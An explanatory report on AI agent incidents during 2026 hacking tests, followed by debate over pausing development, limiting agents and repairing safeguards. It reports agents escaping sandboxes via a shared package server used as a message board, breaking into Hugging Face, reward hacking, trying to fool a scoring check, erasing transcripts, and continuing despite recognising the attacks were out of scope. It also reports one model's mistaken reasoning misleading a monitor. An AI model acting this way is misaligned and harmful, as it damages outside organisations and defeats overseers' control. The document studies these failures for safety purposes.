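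This feedback does not yet seem to be at full strength. In September, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development for a sustained period. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary before publication. A smaller speed-up would still reduce the time for testing, but by less.

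Agents can speed up testing models as well as building them. They can read thousands of transcripts, generate new scenarios and look for weaknesses in a sandbox before another agent finds them. A company could use the weeks it saves to test its models for longer, but a rival with similar agents could use its own saved time to release first.

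## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

A test of how well AI agents can hack has to let them try, so its safety depends on the barriers that contain them. In July 2026, such barriers failed at OpenAI, and agents taking a test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. The investigations that followed produced the most detailed record so far of how agents' behaviour and weak precautions combine.

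ExploitGym gives an agent a piece of software with a particular vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal server, and they escaped through that server.

OpenAI's technical report traces the incident back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff linked the activity to the test but advised that there was no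 need to stop it.

The agents' traffic took the server offline on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, replaced the server with a clean copy, made some fixes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents were back on the internet. By 10 July, they had found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and on 11 July they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

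Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until 20 July, while it was investigating an alert about agents that had attacked its own computers.

This incident was probably a deviation on Apollo's scale. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by revoking access, and some of the remaining agents responded by waiting or telling the others that a credential no longer worked.

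### Persistence, cheating and teamwork

OpenAI had trained the main model, an internal research prototype, to persist and to work with other agents. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and those that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing almost no participation at the three lowest of seven effort settings and about 7% at the highest.

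Many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

An agent given an impossible task can pass only by cheating, which is called reward hacking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, reports that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But the agents thought the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not built such a check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

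The attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how to fool this imaginary check. METR used an AI model to classify the goals of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the scoring system, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to examine these classifications in detail.

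Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, divided the work and followed agents that acted as coordinators. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but give the others useful information. When one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another posted a working copy of the method, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

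The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. One agent refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Restraint also spread through the board, but rarely. In one case, a different agent asked there whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access.

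Some of this behaviour came from training, where agents had earned rewards for getting around faults in broken tasks. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both increased over the training runs behind the main model. The model had also trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the server. The failure of those barriers in the spring may therefore have made agents more likely to try the same thing in July.

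### Haste, choice or error

OpenAI's precautions failed in at least five ways. The company gives technical and organisational reasons and does not mention a deadline or a competitor. This omission is only weak evidence that haste was not a cause, because a company has little reason to disclose that it was in a hurry. The main model was never meant for release, so it had no launch date, although internal research is also part of the race between AI companies.

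The first lapse was that many research workloads shared one login for the package server. Agents used that login to read and write messages, and in June they used it as a starting point for gaining administrator rights. Sharing the login looks like ordinary engineering convenience. OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

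OpenAI had also switched off its production safeguards for the test. Switching off the classifiers is easier to defend than running without monitors that only read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had focused this monitoring on its internal coding agents instead of research workloads. It may have misjudged where the danger lay, or chosen to put its effort into coding agents first.

The handling of the signs in May looks more like an organisational error. An internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access around the time agents first got online. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the board's significance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

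On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They may have been reluctant to interrupt the test, or may have lacked a clear rule about when to stop one. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its new reasoning monitors is false.

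The strongest evidence of haste is the restart on 7 July, only two days after OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the server. A longer pause would have given staff time to work out how the agents were cooperating. But the staff may have trusted their fixes, which did block the June method.

Haste could plausibly explain some of these lapses, but none of the evidence establishes that it did. The incident is strong evidence that weak precautions matter once agents are capable and persistent, but much weaker evidence that competition caused the precautions to be weak.

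### What working safeguards might have done

OpenAI later tested in two ways whether its production safeguards would have helped. In the first test, it gave models ExploitGym tasks with the software and instructions it uses in its products, which tell an agent to stay within bounds. The models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. In the second, OpenAI ran records from the incident through its auto-review system, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

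OpenAI calls both results preliminary, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Its report attributes the production setup to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in another, so it is unclear exactly what produced the hundredfold drop.

If the first result holds up, much of the agents' bad behaviour depended on how OpenAI had set them up. The production instructions made the models less likely to attempt such behaviour, whereas a sandbox only makes attempts less likely to succeed. A company that leaves out these instructions therefore weakens its safeguards and makes its agents more likely to misbehave.

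Even a hundredfold drop in the share of agents that attack can leave some attackers when a company runs enough agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of 20,000 agents would attack an outside system. The production setup would cut the number of attackers from 1,000 to 10. Ten agents could still share what they found, but they could do far less work between them, and the review system would have far fewer actions to check.

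The second result is harder to interpret because it comes from a replay, which cannot show what a persistent agent would have done next if the system had blocked it. OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That warning would have helped only if the team had acted on it, which did not happen in June.

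METR could not settle these questions, because the scope it had agreed with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The scope also excluded the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour arose in training and the company's response. OpenAI chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. METR also says that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by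 its conclusions.

The evidence is uneven because outside investigators have examined what the agents did in July, while the public account of OpenAI's lapses comes mostly from OpenAI.

### Claude and Gemini on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In July, it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests, and in September it added a fourth incident. The prompts had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

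In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, it had changed its view and thought that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet around it was simulated.

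Anthropic tested whether the model could have identified the system as real. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for only about 1%. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might be real but went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live public system stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

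A reminder to leave systems outside the task alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. In the Tencent experiment, agents broke far more rules after a summary left out their limits. Mythos 5, by contrast, could still see the reminder, but its own activity seemed to weaken the effect.

The other Claude models behaved differently:

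- **Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, partly because the company shared its name with the fictional target.
- **An internal research model** stopped when it realised that its target was real. In most of Anthropic's replays, however, it carried on.
- **An early version of Opus 4.6** tried to abort its task, but the command did not work because of a misconfiguration. According to Bouke, it tried to give up seven more times. It eventually broke into outside systems.

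The Opus 4.6 case is the clearest example of a fairly cautious agent causing harm because of a fault in its environment. A working stop command might have prevented the break-in without any change to the model.

Google's Gemini also broke into real systems during tests run by Irregular, the company that had built the tests in all four Anthropic incidents. Bouke, drawing on Irregular's account, records three intrusions and says Gemini stopped each time once it identified the target as real. Opus 4.7 also identified a real target but continued, so the choice of model can affect the outcome even after the barriers have failed. But these are a few uncontrolled cases, and Gemini had already broken in before it stopped.

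The shared contractor, Irregular, also shows how barriers at different companies can fail together. Six of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit occurred in Irregular's tests of models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular timed its report to follow public comments from the customers involved. A developer that relied on public warnings would therefore have had to wait until its rivals had commented publicly.

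Like OpenAI, Anthropic checked afterwards whether its safeguards would have helped. Its newest blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. The system that reviews Claude's actions in its coding product would have blocked two of the three. A different monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing was real. An agent can apparently mislead its monitor this way without trying to.

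### An audit of 22 incidents

Bouke looked for patterns in 22 incidents that developers, evaluators or public bodies had documented between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, the environment let an agent's action take effect outside its authorised scope. Open internet access played a part in 19. In at least six, the agent could not complete its task within its limits, and in another nine it was unclear from the reports whether it could have.

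In 13 incidents, the agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help. Five reports did not mention stopping. The other four incidents involved Gemini, the two Claude models that stopped or tried to, and an earlier Claude model that, in an experiment, contacted regulators and the media without permission.

These numbers mostly reflect how incidents become public, so they are weak evidence that barriers usually fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents at each of two companies make 1,000 forbidden attempts, and that barriers stop 990 at the first company and 500 at the second. If both companies report only the attempts that succeeded, the barriers will have failed in every published case, even though the second company's barriers let through 50 times as many attempts.

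A report written after the damage describes the attempt that worked, and seldom how many others the barriers blocked. The audit has this bias, since 20 of its 22 incidents had an outside effect and the other two were experiments whose designers had kept everything inside a sandbox. Bouke therefore does not use that proportion to estimate how often barriers fail.

The same bias affects the 13 agents that continued. An agent that stops before it does harm gives its developer nothing to disclose, so cautious agents are probably much more common than the audit suggests. Some of the classifications were also uncertain. A second reader agreed with the first in 77% of cases on whether the agent had stopped, but in only 55% on whether the task was possible.

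The audit cannot be used to compare the two routes either. Bouke included only incidents in which an AI agent acted through tools, which excluded cases such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice because of poor testing. Nearly every case involves both an agent and a failed barrier because of how the sample was put together. All but one of the incidents also happened during tests or training, where developers keep detailed records and often switch safeguards off, so the sample may be a poor guide to how agents behave when working for customers.

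Better estimates would require companies to count the attempts that their barriers blocked. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found that six, or about one in 23,500, ended in unauthorised access to a real organisation. But the search missed the fourth incident, and the figure does not show how many agents tried and failed.

### Flawed tests or dangerous agents

The mildest interpretation of these incidents is that faulty tests caused them, not rogue models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observes that both companies' models seemed to be focused on completing their assigned tests and to have no independent goals. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. In September, Anthropic still believed its incidents would not have happened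 if the test machines had been offline as intended.

A less reassuring interpretation is that agents like these will find whatever flaw a company leaves. OpenAI's restart is the best evidence. The company had found the first break-in, replaced the server and blocked the method the agents had used, but new agents got around the fixes within a day. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI warns that a group of agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect system.

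The UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 targeted real software maintainers also weakens the claim that faulty isolation explains all the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to ComplexDiscovery, agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. No agent escaped its sandbox, and AISI found no resulting harm. The test was flawed because a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe its task had no solution, but people also give agents badly described tasks in ordinary work.

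Agents will not necessarily find every flaw. Over the period METR studied, the agents at OpenAI never found a general way to fool the scoring system. They also tried many times to erase past entries from their transcripts but, as far as METR could tell, never succeeded. The Claude incidents provide little evidence about how well agents find hidden weaknesses, because the way to the internet was already open.

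Both interpretations call for better isolation, but they differ on whether it would be enough. If the tests were the whole problem, a company could fix them and continue. The evidence fits the second interpretation better, because the agents kept going when they had good reason to stop, and at OpenAI they got past a fix. If that interpretation is right, companies would have to keep testing their barriers as models improve, and also train the models to stop.

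Anthropic has made some progress on the training. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might be more careful with real systems. If the 30% rate did apply to real systems and each run were independent, ten runs of the same faulty test would have a 97% chance of producing at least one severely harmful action.

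## Expert estimates and the dispute over what to fix first

There have been too few incidents to show how likely a catastrophe is, so numerical estimates have to rely on people's judgment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

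It covered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts scored each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

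The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for four of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Two other categories, security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency, match channels of safety erosion. With mitigations, experts put each between 5% and 10%, the same range as misalignment and competitive dynamics.

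### Why the estimates cannot rank the two routes

The categories overlap, so adding the percentages would count some catastrophes several times. For example, if a company rushed out an agent that escaped and shut down a country's banks, an expert could put that catastrophe under competitive dynamics, misalignment or dangerous capabilities, which covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents.

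The overlap is a particular problem for safety erosion, which does most of its damage by making other risks worse. One expert was especially concerned about competitive dynamics because they lie "upstream" of many other risks. Another thought lack of transparency did little harm in itself and that its effects were better counted under the risks it leads to. Two experts could therefore agree completely about how catastrophes happen and still give these categories very different numbers.

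Experts also rated only the risks in their own fields. Of the 272, 125 listed misalignment as a field and 68 listed competitive dynamics, so somewhat different groups produced the two figures. Specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. In a separate question, everyone could pick three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Competitive dynamics was not in the top five, although its average severity rating tied for the highest.

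The estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, but this may not mean that the race is the easiest problem to fix, because the survey described the mitigations in a single sentence. One expert might have imagined a testing law and another an international treaty. An expert on misalignment expected much of the improvement to come from two remedies that people often present as alternatives: slower AI progress and rules that forced companies to adopt basic internal security.

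The definition of catastrophe is another difficulty because it is based only on how bad the harm is, whereas loss of control also depends on whether people can stop the harm.

Above all, nobody asked the experts to compare the two routes. The list had no categories for the shift to agents, shortened tests or loosened safeguards. The experts also answered months before the agent incidents of July 2026, which may have changed some of their minds. The survey is good evidence that many experts take both AI misuse and misalignment seriously, but it helps little in deciding which route to address first.

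### Slowing the race

In 2026, many people at AI companies began to call for slower development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, 1,386 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not say when anyone should use it.

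In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier.

The best argument for a slowdown is that every other remedy takes time. Testers need weeks to build believable scenarios, and engineers need months to isolate a network. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also weaken the incentive to cut corners in the race models, where a careful firm loses the market.

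The main objection to a pause is that some competitors would carry on. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei also rejects a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks a pause could help bring China to an agreement. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This answers part of Bessent's objection, but the plan still depends on knowing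 how far behind China is, and misjudging the gap in either direction could do serious harm.

People who want a slowdown also disagree about how to impose one. Amodei would let the government block a model that became more capable without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's method depends on tests of whether a model is safe enough, which are often unreliable. A cap avoids that problem, but it would also slow harmless research, and inspectors would need to see what companies use their computers for.

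### Six weeks of delay, two or three days gained

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay is a small test of what one company can do alone. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

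The estimate is so small largely because other research continues during the delay. If the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster (an invented figure), going without it for six weeks would set that research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

A waiting period that applied to every new model would have a larger effect. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that if companies applied the longer wait to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

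In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During the wait, researchers could continue to use the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is between a sixth and a third of that. These estimates and Lifland's are not independent, because they rely on the same forecasting model, and Lifland describes his own as highly uncertain.

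Some critics think that even a much longer wait would not address the problem. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström argues that Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop.

Days of delay are a poor measure of Anthropic's decision, however, because its main purpose was to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. In six weeks, 100 people do about 11 person-years of work. The decision may therefore do more to repair safety practices than to slow the race.

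Even if a slowdown stopped every company from building a more capable model, the existing models would remain. Criminals could still use open-weight models to break into computers, and thieves could still steal closed models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that already exist, so similar incidents could happen again. Businesses could also keep handing work to today's agents, which could gradually reduce people's influence. The danger from more powerful systems would return when the slowdown ended, unless researchers had used the time to make them safer.

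### Limiting agents or building systems without goals

Limits on autonomy would address the source of the most severe scenarios. A system that pursues no goals has no reason to resist correction, so its developer does not need safeguards strong enough to stop a system that is trying to evade them. The developer also has less need to find every rare harmful disposition before release, because a bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it.

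Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, is concerned about "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Such limits might prevent this. For example, a law could require a named person to approve each purchase of computing power without banning agents that sort email or correct code.

A stricter version would replace agents with systems such as Scientist AI, which only estimates probabilities. A milder one would set a maximum level of autonomy for each use, so that an agent could draft a bank transfer but not send it. Amodei's waiting period would also limit agents, but only narrowly and temporarily. During those weeks, a new model could do other work but could not help make its successors more capable.

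The hardest problem for this approach is that a customer or a thief can easily turn an adviser into an agent. Businesses have good reasons to want agents, so demand would remain even if the race between developers slowed. A company that obeyed the limits could lose customers to one that did not. Limits on agents therefore need good security and enforcement, and a country that adopted them alone would face the same objection as one that paused alone.

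The limits also have a cost for safety, because a strict ban would stop agents from helping to test other models.

Even if the limits stopped every AI system from acting on its own, people could still ask AI for help with a weapon, a fraud or a fake photograph and carry out the plan themselves. Cyberattacks would become slower and more expensive but would not stop. Doctors might follow wrong advice, and a tired reviewer might approve everything the system proposed. If officials always followed an AI adviser's recommendations, people could lose much of their influence without formally handing over any decision.

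### Repairing tests, security and monitoring

Repairs have the widest support of the three remedies because the same work helps against several harms. Narrower permissions, for example, can stop a spy, a faulty update or a misaligned agent. Companies can also begin repairs without a treaty. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that developers can reduce many risks at once by securing a model's weights, improving its alignment and filtering its answers, whereas their customers often act too late or on too small a scale.

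Even people who disagree about a pause agree on many of the fixes. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports all three measures but thinks Amodei's overall plan does not go far enough.

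They disagree about whether careful work would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's outlook the "operational excellence theory of alignment". He objects that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A well-run bridge company can follow established engineering methods, but no such methods exist for aligning a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for this and is "not clearly on track to" develop one.

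If Hubinger is right, a company could follow every procedure and still lose control of a sufficiently capable system. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants to combine a slowdown with repairs, by pausing until alignment and security are in a much better state.

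Competition can also undo safety fixes, since a developer pays for its own precautions while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Legal requirements would help, but companies sometimes oppose them. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, noted that OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states while its leaders were calling for restraint. A company's public support for a slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of its intentions than its acceptance of a delay or an audit that puts it at a disadvantage.

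If every company repaired its tests, safeguards, security and transparency as far as current methods allow, most ordinary accidents and many bounded losses of control would probably become rarer. A system capable enough to deceive its testers and get past its barriers would still be dangerous. So would a well-secured model whose owner wanted to use it for mass surveillance, and open-weight models that criminals had already downloaded. If agents became more reliable, people might also delegate more to them, which could speed up gradual disempowerment.

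Some repairs are useful first steps even for people who think another remedy matters more. Governments could not trust an agreement to pause unless inspectors could check what companies were training. Limits on agents would also be hard to enforce if companies kept no reliable record of what their agents did. Anthropic fixed one of the flaws in its monitoring within a day, whereas an international agreement could take years to negotiate.
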